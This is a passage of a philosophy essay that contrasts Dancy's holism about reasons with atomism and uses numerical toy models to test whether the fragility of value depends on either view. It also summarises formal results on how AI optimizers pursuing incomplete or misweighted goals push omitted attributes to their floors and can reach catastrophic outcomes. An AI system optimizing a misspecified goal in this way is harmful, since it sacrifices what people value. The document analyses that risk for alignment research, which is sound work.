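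Garrett Cullity sets out three arguments for such views in the first half of Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory* (2002). The first is that a fact can be a reason only if it suffices to make it true that there is a reason. The fact that I would enjoy something doesn't suffice, since the enjoyment might be sadistic, so the real reason must at least be that I would enjoy it without sadism. The second, from Raz, is that when a consideration counts in one case and not in another, something must explain the difference. If what explains it isn't part of the reason, then something relevant to judging the action falls outside the reasons for and against it, which seems wrong given what a reason is. The third, from Crisp, finds the explanation in the virtues. Doing something enjoyable is sometimes prudent and sometimes cruel, and the ultimate reason is its prudence or its cruelty,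 each of which always counts the same way.

Dancy replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the whole reason isn't a reason at all. On his view, the fact that I promised counts in favour of acting, while the fact that nobody forced me only allows the promise to count. Combining the two facts doesn't produce a further reason, but something more like a guarantee that the combination contains a reason. He sees no argument that a reason needs such a guarantee.

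Cullity supports Dancy on this point by comparing reasons with explanations. Suppose birds damage a vineyard in a year when the trees beside it don't flower. The trees' failure to flower may be part of the explanation if they normally flower before the harvest, but not if they never flower that early, even though early flowers would have prevented the damage. Similarly, someone who goes to the pub to enjoy the evening would have had no reason to go if the enjoyment had been malicious, but it doesn't follow that the absence of malice was part of the reason for going. Cullity answers Raz that malice can be a reason against malicious acts without its absence being a reason for innocent ones, so nothing relevant is left out of the reasons altogether.

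Cullity's argument relies on a close tie between reasons and the thoughts that would motivate a rational person, which an atomist might reject. Whole reasons raise a different problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to the philosopher Price. If reasons are large bundles of facts, the same reason will seldom occur twice, and it becomes doubtful that people act for reasons at all, since hardly anyone has the whole bundle in mind. A reason that could occur only once would never change polarity, but only because there is just one case. Berker warns against defeating holism in this trivial way.

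A shorter whole reason, such as "innocent pleasure", avoids this difficulty. But then a holist and an atomist can agree about every case and disagree only about where the reason ends and its conditions begin. A TLS review of Dancy's book raises the possibility that each theory can be translated into the other. When a murderer suffers a deserved punishment, the atomist can say that the value of punishment outweighs the badness of the pain, and the holist can say that the murder reverses the pain's value. The reviewer suggests that the dispute might then be about which description is more natural.

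A test of fragility therefore has to fix its list of features before anyone sorts a case as holist or atomist. If pleasure counts in favour only when it is innocent, listing "pleasure" gives a feature whose polarity changes, while listing "innocent pleasure" gives one whose polarity is constant, even though every future has the same value either way. The fairest choice is to use the dimensions that people arguing about fragility name, such as pleasure and novelty, without adding conditions afterwards.

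### Views in between

Crisp distinguishes strong holism from weak holism. Against strong holism, he argues that Dancy's examples involve reasons that aren't ultimate, and that it is hard to see how some principles could have exceptions, such as the principle that making a non-rational being suffer always counts against an action. His more general worry about weak holism is that if justifying an action is like explaining an event, a complete justification might include everything the result depends on, which would bring back whole reasons. Cullity's vineyard example suggests a way to resist this, since even good explanations leave out conditions people can take for granted.

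Cullity defends weak particularism about reasons, on which some considerations change polarity and others never do. Enjoyment usually counts in favour of an action, but not when it is enjoyment of someone else's suffering. Making others suffer for your own enjoyment always counts against an action. Even if hurting an evil megalomaniac would save the world, Cullity argues, it would be wrong to do it for fun. Enjoyment can count either way because it can have good or bad objects, and a description that leaves out the object doesn't settle which. Needs, interests, promises and laws work similarly, since each can serve a bad purpose. Adding the bad purpose to the description often gives a reason that never changes polarity.

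According to Tsu (2018), in *Reason Holism, Individuation and Embeddedness*, Hooker, Crisp, David McNaughton and Piers Rawling accept holism about non-moral considerations, but hold that considerations described in terms of virtues, such as honesty or justice, always count the same way. Dancy disagrees, saying that it might be considerate to wipe a torturer's brow, but that is hardly a reason to do it.

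These views matter because one convincing example of a changing reason refutes atomism without establishing strict holism. Piller (2006), in *Particularism and the structure of reasons*, argues that holism is true "but uninterestingly so", because principles about a weaker relation than being a reason explain it best.

### Berker's argument

Berker argues that Dancy's position leaves no coherent idea of what a reason is. He objects to combining holism with the claim that no finite formula gives the right verdict from the reasons in a case and their weights.

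Berker considers several accounts of what it could mean to call something a reason. On one account, a reason is something that would settle the matter if nothing else were relevant. Holists can't accept this account, because if lying would settle the matter against an action whenever it was the only relevant feature, that is true of lying in every case, so lying would always be a reason against. They can't accept the removal conception either, as Dancy's friendship example illustrates.

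The remaining idea is that a reason for an action counts in favour of it, or of its being right. Berker replies that this makes sense only for some ways of combining reasons. Let *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> be the weights of two reasons, positive for reasons in favour and negative for reasons against. If the total is *r*<sub>1</sub> + *r*<sub>2</sub>, strengthening a reason in favour always raises it. The same is true of *r*<sub>1</sub><sup>3</sup> + *r*<sub>2</sub>, although that isn't a simple sum. But if the total is *r*<sub>1</sub> × *r*<sub>2</sub>, a reason in favour of weight 3 and a reason against of weight −2 give −6, and strengthening the reason in favour to 4 lowers the total to −8. Two reasons against, of weights −3 and −2, give +6. It is hard to see what "in favour" and "against" mean under such a rule.

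Berker calls a way of combining reasons quasi-additive if reasons in favour always raise the total and reasons against always lower it. Berker argues that someone who thinks the combining rule is too complex to write down has little basis for claiming to know that it is quasi-additive. Similarly, if the force one particle exerts on another depended on every other particle present, and no formula gave the total force from the individual ones, it would be unclear what anyone meant by an individual force.

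Lechler (2012), in *Do Particularists Have a Coherent Notion of a Reason for Action?*, replies that a rule can be impossible to write down and still be quasi-additive. Suppose that in some situations the right method is to add up all the reasons, and in others it is to double the reasons against before adding. There might be no finite way to state which method applies in which situations, yet a reason against lowers the total under both. Berker had anticipated such patchworks and gave an example that is not quasi-additive, in which the method subtracts 500 points whenever *r*<sub>1</sub> is exactly 10. Lechler answers that only some patchworks have this problem. A holist could also infer from how reasons have behaved in all the cases considered so far that they are quasi-additive, without knowing the whole rule.

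Dancy also claims that a second reason on the same side can weaken a case, which makes his view harder to defend. Lechler defends him with an example about choosing a bar. Suppose the live music at one bar counts 3 points in its favour and the musicians' lack of skill counts 6 against, for a total of −3. Then the listener learns that they play folk music, which he doesn't much like, and this counts 1 point against. But he minds poor playing less in folk music, so the lack of skill now counts only 3 against. The total rises to 3 − 3 − 1 = −1, although the new fact is a reason against going. Lechler separates the fact's direct contribution as a reason, which is negative, from its indirect contribution as an attenuator, which is positive and larger. The idea of a reason remains coherent as long as reasons for an option contribute positively to it, and reasons against it negatively, in their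 direct contributions.

Lechler's reply seems to show that the two claims don't contradict each other, but it doesn't remove Berker's suspicion that holists are assuming knowledge of a rule they say nobody can state. The more useful point for fragility is that Berker's argument needs both claims and, as Berker grants, doesn't refute holism alone. A countermodel comes with a formula for the value of every future, so the argument gives no reason to think that the holist column of the table must be empty.

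### Identifying the thesis a writer is using

Writers use the same words for different theses, so it helps to ask the following questions about any claim that values or reasons depend on context.

1. Does the claim concern reasons, or the value of parts and wholes? Dancy's definition of holism is about reasons. Invariability and additivity, as Brown defines them, are about value.
2. When the context changes, does the feature stop counting or change sides? If so, the writer is denying constant polarity. If it only counts for more or less, the writer is denying constant weight, and may still be an atomist by Dancy's definition.
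3. Does the writer mean all features or only some, and would a merely possible exception matter? One possible exception refutes atomism. Strict holism requires a possible exception for every reason.
4. How much does the description of the feature include? A writer who says "innocent pleasure" always counts in favour may agree with one who says "pleasure" sometimes doesn't.
5. If the complaint is that the whole differs from the sum of its parts, are these the values that the parts have alone or the values they have together? Only a mismatch with the values they have together violates additivity for someone who rejects invariability.
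6. Does "atomism" have some other meaning? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Value Theory* calls Moore an atomist about value, although he rejects additivity. Brown (2014), in *The composition of reasons*, uses the word for the view that all reasons reduce to the smallest ones, and argues for "Wholism", on which whole reasons are fundamental.

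## Can the future be fragile if every feature always counts the same way?

Suppose an optimizer can divide 30 units of resources in any way among three dimensions of value: pleasure, contact with reality and novelty. Let *P*, *R* and *N* be the number of units that go to each. The optimizer's goal is right about pleasure and contact with reality but omits novelty. This omission is a disaster under one atomist rule for valuing futures but not under another. Both rules assign extinction a value of 0.

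### Model A: a plain sum

The first rule adds three square roots:

value = √*P* + √*R* + √*N*

The square roots give each dimension diminishing returns, so the first unit of novelty adds 1 to the value of the future and the tenth adds only 0.16. Each dimension's contribution depends only on its own level, and raising that level always makes the future better. Model A is therefore atomist by Dancy's definition. It also meets the two stricter conditions that people sometimes include in the definition of atomism, constant weight and additivity.

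The best future splits the resources evenly. Each dimension gets 10 units and contributes 3.16, for a total of 9.49. The optimizer's score doesn't rise when it puts resources into novelty, so it gives novelty nothing and the other two dimensions 15 units each. That future is worth 2 × √15, or 7.75, which is 82% of the best. Moving novelty's 10 units to the other two dimensions loses 3.16 points and gains 1.42.

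An 18% loss would not ruin the future, so Model A is a consistent case of atomism without fragility. Atomism alone therefore doesn't imply fragility. But an atomist doesn't have to see Yudkowsky's endless replay as a very good future with a minor flaw.

### Model B: a penalty for repetition

Model B keeps the three square roots and subtracts a penalty when *N* is below 10:

penalty = 8 × (1 − *N*/10)

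The penalty is 8 points when there is no novelty, 4 points when *N* is 5, and zero when *N* is 10 or more. The best future has 10 units of novelty, so it is still worth 9.49. The optimizer's goal includes neither novelty nor the penalty for lacking it, so the optimizer still chooses 15, 15, 0. This future is now worth 7.75 − 8 = −0.25, slightly worse than extinction.

Model B is as atomist as Model A. The penalty depends only on *N*, not on pleasure or contact with reality, and an extra unit of novelty improves every future. Novelty therefore always counts in a future's favor, even though its net contribution is negative at 5 units (2.24 − 4 = −1.76) and positive at 10 (+3.16). Similarly, paying off half of a debt helps a person who still owes the rest.

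A more serious objection is that an empty universe also has no novelty, so it seems to incur the full penalty, which would make extinction worth −8. The replay would then be 7.75 points above extinction and the best future 17.49 points above it, so the replay would keep 44% of the value. The answer is to apply the penalty to repetition rather than to lack of novelty. Nothing repeats in an empty universe, so extinction is worth 0, whereas the replay has as much repetition as a future can have and still incurs the full penalty. Value is still a sum, with repetition as a fourth feature that counts against a future wherever it occurs.

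### How much a sum can lose

Model B is fragile to one omission. The test version of fragility requires at least two omissions that each lose more than half of the best attainable value, and a simple proof shows that many additive views can't meet it.

Suppose a future's value is the sum of what its dimensions contribute, where each contribution depends only on that dimension's own level and is never negative. Let *B* be the value of the best attainable future, and *b* the part of *B* that comes from the dimension the goal omits.

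1. In the best future, the dimensions in the goal together contribute *B* − *b*.
2. The optimizer could have chosen that future. It chose the one in which the dimensions in its goal contribute the most, so in its future they contribute at least *B* − *b*.
3. The omitted dimension contributes at least 0.
4. The optimizer's future is therefore worth at least *B* − *b*, and the omission costs at most *b*.

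Omitting a dimension loses at most the value it contributes to the best future. If omitting novelty lost more than half of *B*, novelty would have to contribute more than half of *B*. If the same were true of contact with reality, the two together would contribute more than all of *B*, and the remaining dimensions would have to contribute negative value, which the assumptions rule out. So there is at most one dimension whose omission can lose more than half of *B*, no matter how strong the optimizer is or how scarce resources are. By the same bound, if there are forty dimensions, omitting one at random loses at most 2.5% of *B* on average.

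A single dimension can still be decisive. If novelty counts four times as much as in Model A, value is √*P* + √*R* + 4√*N*. The best future is then worth 23.24, and the optimizer's is still worth 7.75, or 33% as much. But novelty now supplies 89% of the best future's value, which leaves too little for any other dimension to be decisive as well.

*In Praise of Boredom* puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of a short list of the most important human qualities. Yudkowsky makes the plural claim about them: he thinks that losing any one would lose most of the future's expected value. If value were a sum with no negative contributions, each of the three would have to supply more than half of the best future's value, which is impossible. The plural claim therefore requires either that some dimension can go far below zero or that value isn't additive, for example because the dimensions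 are multiplied.

The less a dimension contributes at its best, the further below zero its floor must be for its omission to do the same damage. If an omitted dimension can fall to −*f*, step 3 of the proof gives −*f* instead of 0, and the omission can reduce the future's value by up to *b* + *f*. Suppose ten equally important dimensions each supply 10% of the best future's value, *B*. For one omission to remove more than half of that value, the dimension's floor must be lower than −40% of *B*, and to remove all of it, the floor must be −90% or lower. An atomist who adds up values can believe this last claim, but it is a bold view, because the absence of one good thing would have to be about as bad as the other nine combined are good.

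Model B satisfies the plural version if we add a second penalty of the same size for losing touch with reality, equal to 8 × (1 − *R*/10) when *R* is below 10. The table gives the value of the optimizer's future for each omission.

| The goal omits | Optimizer's choice (*P*, *R*, *N*) | Model A | Model B | Model B with the second penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10, 10, 10 | 9.49 | 9.49 | 9.49 |
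| Novelty | 15, 15, 0 | 7.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Contact with reality | 15, 0, 15 | 7.75 | 7.75 | −0.25 |
| Pleasure | 0, 15, 15 | 7.75 | 7.75 | 7.75 |

In the last column, omitting novelty or contact with reality ruins the future, while omitting pleasure lowers its value by 18%. *Value is Fragile* describes this pattern. The ruined futures have negative value, so the model meets Yudkowsky's stricter standard as well as the lenient one. Every feature in the model always counts the same way, so fragility doesn't presuppose holism.

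The answer to the objection about extinction matters even more here. If an empty universe incurred both penalties, it would be worth −16, and each ruined future would keep 62% of the value. No contribution would then be lower than it is in extinction, so the proof would rule out the plural claim.

### Omitted attributes and their floors

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more general results about incomplete goals. In their model, a state of the world consists of the levels of several attributes, each with a minimum. True utility is continuous and strictly increases with every attribute. A cost function, which also increases with every attribute, determines which states are feasible. The AI system's goal depends on only some of the attributes and strictly increases with each of those. The system changes the world gradually, passing only through feasible states, and its score on this goal approaches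 the highest it can reach.

In the model, utility rises with every attribute at all levels of the others, so each attribute always counts in favour. Polarity is therefore constant, but utility need not be a sum of the attributes' separate contributions.

Their first theorem is that if the process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. Otherwise the system could reduce an omitted attribute a little further and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in its goal. This is why novelty ends at 0 in the running model.

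Driving an omitted feature to its minimum need not be harmful. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example in which the true value is *x* + 2*y*, the total *x* + *y* can't exceed 5, and the goal covers only *y*. Each unit of *y* adds twice as much value as a unit of *x* and takes up the same share of the total, so maximizing the goal and maximizing the true value both give *y* = 5 and *x* = 0.

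The second theorem gives a condition for unlimited harm. Harm is unlimited if, for any level of utility, however low, optimizing the incomplete goal eventually pushes true utility to that level or below, provided the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this holds for every incomplete goal of the kind they consider if and only if the problem satisfies a condition called compactness. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that either requires more resources than are available or is very bad. A problem satisfies compactness if, for example, utility and resource use are both sums of separate terms, the utility gained per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows, and the resources needed for a further unit of the attribute never become negligible. The theorem therefore covers many utility functions that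 are ordinary sums.

The theorem depends heavily on the phrase "low enough". One reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper for the machine learning conference NeurIPS gave this rough summary of the theorem: an optimal agent will do arbitrarily badly if some area of the space of outcomes is arbitrarily bad.

Their recommender system, whose goal includes revenue and engagement but omits diversity and well-being, shows what happens without such an area. True utility is the sum of the four attributes, and the squares of their levels can total at most 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each attribute is at 5. If diversity and well-being can fall no lower than zero, the system raises revenue and engagement to 7.07 each, for a utility of 14.1, or 71% of the maximum.

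Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell report that optimizing any pair of the four attributes eventually makes things worse than they were at the start. That is compatible with keeping 71%. A feed that starts with revenue and engagement at 3 and diversity and well-being at 6 has a utility of 18, so if it ends at 14.1 it is worse off but still has most of its initial utility.

Lowering the floors wouldn't make this particular example any worse, because the optimizer would still stop at zero. The square of −5 is 25, so pushing diversity below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them. The general model excludes this by requiring that increasing any attribute always use more resources, but the example meets that requirement only where the attributes aren't negative.

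Neth gives an example that does meet the requirement. A future's value is its happiness *x* plus its beauty *y*, and the constraint is 2<sup>*x*</sup> + 2<sup>*y*</sup> ≤ 20. The best future has 3.32 of each and is worth 6.64. An optimizer that maximizes only happiness reaches 4.25 and leaves no beauty, which preserves 64% of the best future's value. Neth writes that "the lower bound rescues us," because beauty cannot fall below zero.

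If the floor for beauty were −10 instead of 0, the same optimizer would lower beauty to −10 to raise happiness from 4.25 to 4.32, because beauty has no weight in its goal. The future would then be worth −5.68. Even with a floor of −1, it would be worth 3.29, just under half the value of the best future. Happiness and beauty play symmetrical roles, so if happiness had the same floor, optimizing for beauty alone would produce an equally bad future. This second additive case meets the plural version of fragility without a separate penalty.

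Raising a floor has the opposite effect. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the system keeps every omitted attribute at its current level and scores the other attributes correctly given those levels, a higher score always means higher true utility. If novelty in Model B starts at 5 units and the optimizer may not reduce it, the optimizer chooses 5 units of novelty and 12.5 of each of the other two attributes. This allocation is worth 5.31, or 56% of the best possible value, instead of −0.25.

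### Making things worse and losing almost everything

Neth also objects that compactness excludes every utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. Neth imagines running the total *x* + *y* through an S-shaped function that keeps utility between 0 and 1. This doesn't change any rankings, so the optimizer makes the same choice and still misses the best future, even though compactness now fails.

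Fragility also depends on how much value is lost, and the S-shaped function changes that amount a great deal. It gives the best future a utility of 0.999 and the optimizer's future 0.986. If extinction is the point where happiness and beauty are both zero, its utility is 0.5, and the optimizer's future keeps 97% of the value instead of 64%. Two people could rank all futures identically and still disagree about how much value the omission loses, because they would accept different gambles that risk extinction.

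Neth proposes two conditions to replace compactness. Minimal Balance requires that in every best feasible state, at least one omitted feature is above its floor, so an optimizer that drives all the omitted features to their floors can't reach a best state. Actual Balance requires that some omitted feature is above its floor today, and that every feasible state with this feature at its floor is worse than today's. Under this condition, optimization eventually makes the world worse than it is today.

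These conditions explain when incomplete goals do harm more plausibly than compactness does, but they don't establish fragility. Model A satisfies Minimal Balance, since its best future contains novelty. It also satisfies Actual Balance if the world starts at 8, 8, 8, which is worth 8.49, because no future without novelty is worth more than 7.75. Yet the optimizer keeps 82% of the best value. Neth counts it as an advantage that Actual Balance depends only on how futures rank and Minimal Balance only on which are best. For the same reason, neither condition determines how large a share of the value survives.

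### Goals that include every dimension

A goal that includes every dimension can also fail, even if each dimension always counts the same way. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study goals that rise with every attribute people care about but trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. As in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, true value rises with every attribute but need not be a sum of separate contributions from each.

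Their theorem concerns futures on the frontier, where no attribute can rise unless another falls. If the attributes can't grow without limit, then for any future on the frontier, some goal that rises with every attribute would lead a strong enough optimizer to that future. The worst future on the frontier therefore determines how bad the result of optimizing such a goal can be. One of their examples is an AI system that buys ingredients and prepares meals for a restaurant. Its goal rises with both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but it could still maximize meals and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

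In the running model, the frontier is the set of ways to spend the full 30 units. The goal *P* + 0.9*R* + 0.9*N* includes all three dimensions, but it has no diminishing returns and slightly favours pleasure, so the optimizer spends everything on pleasure. The result is worth 5.48 in Model A, or 58% of the best, and −2.52 in Model B. No goal of this kind can do worse in either model. Such goals distort the dimensions but don't omit any, so they don't bear directly on the test version of fragility. But the results fit the same pattern, in which an atomist future is ruined only if something in it can go far enough below zero.

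### A theorem about whole outcomes

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) assign each possible outcome a true reward between −1 and 1, without dividing value into dimensions. In their model, the designer gives the agent an imperfect version of these rewards. The agent learns how its environment works, then chooses the course of action with the highest expected score.

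Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two kinds of ignorant agent. The first knows nothing about the world or the designer's values and is mostly harmless. A robot with an untrained neural network, for example, would probably fall over and lie there. The second is highly capable but has an arbitrary goal, and it is far more dangerous because it would rearrange the world to suit that goal. Marklund and colleagues consider settings in which the second agent does much worse on average than the first, and they call performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the two.

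They use mutual information, which measures in bits how much a goal reveals about the true rewards. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the designer conveys the goal in a message of fixed length, the message must contain at least as many bits as the goal reveals about the true rewards.

Their main theorem gives a minimum for any goal that avoids catastrophe:

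bits needed ≥ (1/*a*) × *D*

Here *a* measures how attainable outcomes are. For each outcome, there is a highest probability with which an agent that understands its environment could bring it about. This probability is averaged over the possible environments, and *a* is the largest average for any outcome. The other factor, *D*, measures how far the safety threshold lies above the results of pursuing an arbitrary goal. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between two biased coins. The first coin's probability of heads is the safety threshold. The second coin's is the average reward from the best arbitrary goal plus half the standard deviation of that reward.

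Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the second coin's probability is 0.01. Then *D* is about 2.3 bits. If no outcome is attainable with an average probability above one in a million, a safe goal needs at least 2.3 million bits. The multiplier of one million is so large because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so the goal has to work like a long list of safe outcomes instead of identifying just one. For an AI agent that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

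The theorem requires the true rewards to be independent of what the agent can attain, and the rewards of different outcomes to be independent draws from the same distribution. The second requirement has strong consequences for how features count, so the theorem may not be as neutral between holism and atomism as it looks, even though it isn't stated in terms of pleasure, novelty, sums or enablers.

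Imagine there are a thousand pairs of futures, with no future in more than one pair, and the two futures in each pair differ only in how much novelty they contain. If the rewards are independent and no two are equal, the more novel future in each pair is equally likely to be the better or the worse one. The chance that it is better in all thousand pairs is 1 in 2<sup>1000</sup>. Novelty would almost certainly count in favour in some pairs and against in others, and so would any other feature named in advance. So although the theorem includes no rule for combining features, its assumptions make it extremely unlikely that every feature always counts the same way.

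Independent rewards also exclude the main reason additive values are easy to specify. Thirty whole units of resources can be divided among ten dimensions in about 212 million ways. If value is a sum, the designer needs only the contribution of each dimension at each level from 0 to 30, which is 310 numbers. If rewards are independent, the designer can't infer anything about the reward for one division from the reward for another.

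Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They prove a second version of the theorem in which outcomes fall into known groups, where every outcome in a group has the same reward and rewards are independent across groups. The formula stays the same, except that *a* now measures how attainable the groups are. They argue that generalizing within groups is unlikely to help much in practice, since similar outcomes tend to be about equally attainable. But if value is a sum, we can also make inferences between groups, because 10 units of pleasure contribute the same amount to a quiet future as to a crowded one.

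The theorem therefore doesn't provide another atomist case of fragility. It also doesn't show that fragility needs holism, because it proves that independent rewards are sufficient for the bound, not that they are necessary.

Another theorem by Cross and colleagues comes closer to real neutrality. It applies to every continuous value function on a bounded space of possible worlds, including sums, with values scaled so that the worst world is 0 and the best is 1. It shows that a goal can match true value as closely as you like across nearly all worlds and still lead a strong optimizer to the worst one. In the proof, the goal's score has a very narrow spike at that world, which random testing would almost never find. But such a goal is wrong about a few particular worlds and doesn't omit a dimension of value. Cross and colleagues describe this goal as not particularly natural, and they prove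 only that such goals exist, not that training is likely to produce one.

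## Can features depend on context without making the future fragile?

The atomist column of the table is now complete. An omission does limited damage in Model A, the plain sum, but ruins the future in Model B, which adds penalties for repetition and for losing touch with reality. The holist column still needs a model for each of these outcomes. The optimizer again divides 30 units among pleasure (*P*), contact with reality (*R*) and novelty (*N*), but now a dimension's contribution to a future depends on what else is true of that future.

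### Model C: novelty as an enabler

In Model C, nothing has any value unless there is enough novelty:

value = √*P* + √*R* + √*N* if *N* is at least 5, and otherwise 0

The best future is still the even split, worth 9.49. An optimizer whose goal omits novelty scores every future as if it had 10 units of novelty, so it treats the condition as always met. It chooses 15, 15, 0, which is worth 0, the same as extinction.

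An extra unit of pleasure or contact with reality improves a future with 5 units of novelty but adds nothing to a future with 4. Novelty has two roles, like the offensiveness of the funny remark. It enables the other dimensions to count, and it is also good in its own right once there is enough of it. But raising novelty from 1 unit to 2 leaves the future's value at 0, so it too can count for nothing. Every dimension therefore loses its polarity in some possible future, which satisfies even the strict reading of holism.

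So far, only omitting novelty is ruinous. To meet the plural version of fragility, we can add a second condition, that *R* must also be at least 5. A goal that omits contact with reality then leads to 15, 0, 15, which is also worth 0. No dimension contributes less than zero in this model. The proof that an additive view with that property allows at most one ruinous omission doesn't apply here, because it assumed that each dimension's contribution depends only on its own level, which isn't true in this model.

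In Model C, dependence on context causes harm only because the optimizer sacrifices the enabling condition. A goal that omits pleasure but includes the other two dimensions leads to 0 for pleasure and 15 for each of the others. This keeps 82% of the value, even though pleasure still depends on context just as much.

### Model D: novelty that changes sides

Suppose that novelty is good for beings with lasting memory, who can build on what they learn, and bad for beings who find any change distressing. The rule then has two cases:

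- for beings with lasting memory, value = √*P* + √*R* + √*N*
- for beings distressed by change, value = √*P* + √*R* − √*N*

An optimizer that ignores novelty chooses 15, 15, 0 in both cases, for a value of 7.75. Beings with lasting memory could have had 9.49, so their future keeps 82% of the best attainable value. For beings distressed by change, 15, 15, 0 is the best future, so they get 100%. Letting the optimizer decide which beings will exist doesn't make things much worse, because the best attainable future is then worth 9.49 and an optimizer that ignores novelty still achieves 7.75 with either kind of being.

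Novelty's value reverses completely in this model, yet the optimizer loses little by ignoring it. A strict holist might object that pleasure and contact with reality still count in favour of every future. We can meet the objection by imagining other kinds of beings. For some, pleasure counts against a future, perhaps because they don't deserve it. For others, contact with reality counts against it, perhaps because the truth would only torment them. If only one dimension reverses for each kind of being, leaving a dimension out of the goal is never ruinous. In the worst case, pleasure counts against the future and the goal omits novelty. The best future then splits the 30 units between reality and novelty and is worth 7.75, while the optimizer puts them all into reality and gets 5.48, or 71% as much.

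All four cells of the table now have a consistent case.

| | Holist | Atomist |
|---|---|---|
| **Fragile** | Model C with both conditions: omitting novelty or contact with reality leaves 0% | Model B with both penalties: omitting novelty or contact with reality leaves slightly less than 0% |
| **Not fragile** | Model D, extended to all three dimensions: every omission leaves at least 71% | Model A: every omission leaves 82% |

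Holism therefore neither guarantees fragility nor rules it out, and the same is true of atomism.

### The borderline case of a product

If the value of a future is *P* × *R* × *N*, the even split is worth 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. If any one dimension is omitted, the optimizer gives it nothing, and the future is worth 15 × 15 × 0 = 0. Every omission is ruinous under this formula, which is a stronger claim than Yudkowsky makes.

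The product is harder to assign to a column. An extra unit of pleasure adds *R* × *N* to the value, which is 100 at the even split, 15 if there are 15 units of reality and 1 of novelty, and 0 if there is no novelty. Constant weight and additivity therefore both fail. Constant polarity holds as long as the other factors are above zero. When one of them is zero, extra pleasure adds no value, which is enough to make atomism false if Dancy's definition is taken literally. But no factor ever counts against a future, so the product has no reversal like the one in Dancy's drug case.

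We can avoid the problem by adding 0.1 to each factor, so that none of them can reach zero:

value = (*P* + 0.1) × (*R* + 0.1) × (*N* + 0.1)

The best future is now worth 10.1³, or about 1,030. A goal that omits novelty leads to a future worth 15.1 × 15.1 × 0.1, or about 22.8, which is 2.2% of the best. (Extinction is worth 0.001, too little to affect the percentage.) Omitting either of the other two dimensions gives the same result. Every dimension now counts in favour of every future, so atomism holds in Dancy's official sense of constant polarity, though not in the senses that require constant weight or additivity. This may be a more attractive countermodel than Model B, because it doesn't require believing that the lack of one good thing is bad enough to cancel out all the others.

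In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider futures whose value is the product of five factors, each drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, but the average future is worth only about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile is worth 0.034, only 7% of the value of one at the 99.9th percentile (about 0.48), which they treat as the best feasible future here. They compare this to a person whose life is going well in every respect except for chronic pain or severe depression, and whose wellbeing might be much closer to that of the median life than to the best lives. The figures are for random futures, with no optimizer and no incomplete goal. They show that near-best futures are rare if value is a product, which is different from showing that omissions are ruinous.

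### The same ranking, a different loss

A product of positive factors ranks futures in exactly the same order as a sum does, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

log(*P* × *R* × *N*) = log *P* + log *R* + log *N*

This may suggest that the product was additive all along. Schwarz defends a view of this kind in *Is value additive?*, holding that the condition that matters is separability, which has nothing to do with numbers. Values are separable if a swap that improves one complete state of the world, such as replacing 3 units of novelty with 4, also improves every other state where we can make it. Given some technical assumptions, a sum can then always rank the states correctly. The product with 0.1 added to each factor is separable. Models C and D aren't, because more pleasure or novelty helps in some futures and not in others.

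As with Neth's S-shaped function, though, the same ranking is compatible with a very different loss. If we add up the logarithms of the factors in the adjusted product, extinction scores −6.91, the optimizer's future 3.13 and the best future 6.94. On a scale from extinction (0%) to the best future (100%), the optimizer's future is then at 72%, compared with 2.2% under the product.

The two rules rank gambles differently. Someone who values futures by the sum of logarithms would prefer the optimizer's future for certain to a coin flip between the best future and extinction, whereas someone who values them by the product would give up the optimizer's future for a 3% chance of the best one. So the proof about additive views applies only when value is a sum on the scale set by gambles. If a factor can be zero, the sum of logarithms isn't a usable scale at all, because the logarithm falls towards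 minus infinity as the factor approaches zero.

### Moore and Dancy on parts and wholes

Someone can reject additivity, then, without being a holist in Dancy's sense, as Moore deliberately did. Hurka (2003) explains in *Moore in the Middle* that Moore thought a thing's intrinsic value can depend only on what the thing is like in itself. To find that value, Moore imagined a universe containing only that thing and asked whether it would be good. So a part must have the same value in every whole. If two things worth 5 each make a whole worth 15, the extra 5 belongs to the whole "as a whole", and we add it to the values of the parts.

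Fletcher's case of a man who enjoys believing that a woman admires him shows how Moore's account differs from Dancy's. In Fletcher's figures for Moore, the man's pleasure is always worth +5. Her attitude is worth +5 if she admires him, 0 if she is indifferent and −5 if she loathes him. The corresponding wholes are worth +20, +3 and −10, none of which equals the sum of the values of its parts. On Dancy's account, the value of the pleasure itself changes. The table shows what the pleasure would have to be worth on his account to give the same totals, assuming that its value and the value of her attitude are added together.

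| Her attitude | Value of her attitude | Moore: value of the pleasure | Moore: extra value of the whole | Dancy: value of the pleasure | Total on both accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admiration | +5 | +5 | +10 | +15 | +20 |
| Indifference | 0 | +5 | −2 | +3 | +3 |
| Loathing | −5 | +5 | −10 | −5 | −10 |

We can do the same with any other set of totals. A follower of Dancy can assign to one of the parts whatever extra value a follower of Moore assigns to the whole, and vice versa. Hurka (1998) showed in *Two Kinds of Organic Unity* that the two accounts can always reach the same conclusions about the overall value of a state of affairs.

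The completed table can therefore be read in more than one way. In the future that the optimizer chooses in Model C, a follower of Dancy can say that the pleasure and the contact with reality have each lost all their value. A follower of Moore can say that each is still worth 3.87, and that the whole has a further value of −7.75, which cancels them out. We could also redescribe Model B by saying that repetition makes the pleasure bad, instead of counting repetition as a separate bad thing. The countermodels still work, because each needs only one consistent reading that fits its column.

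### When additivity matters

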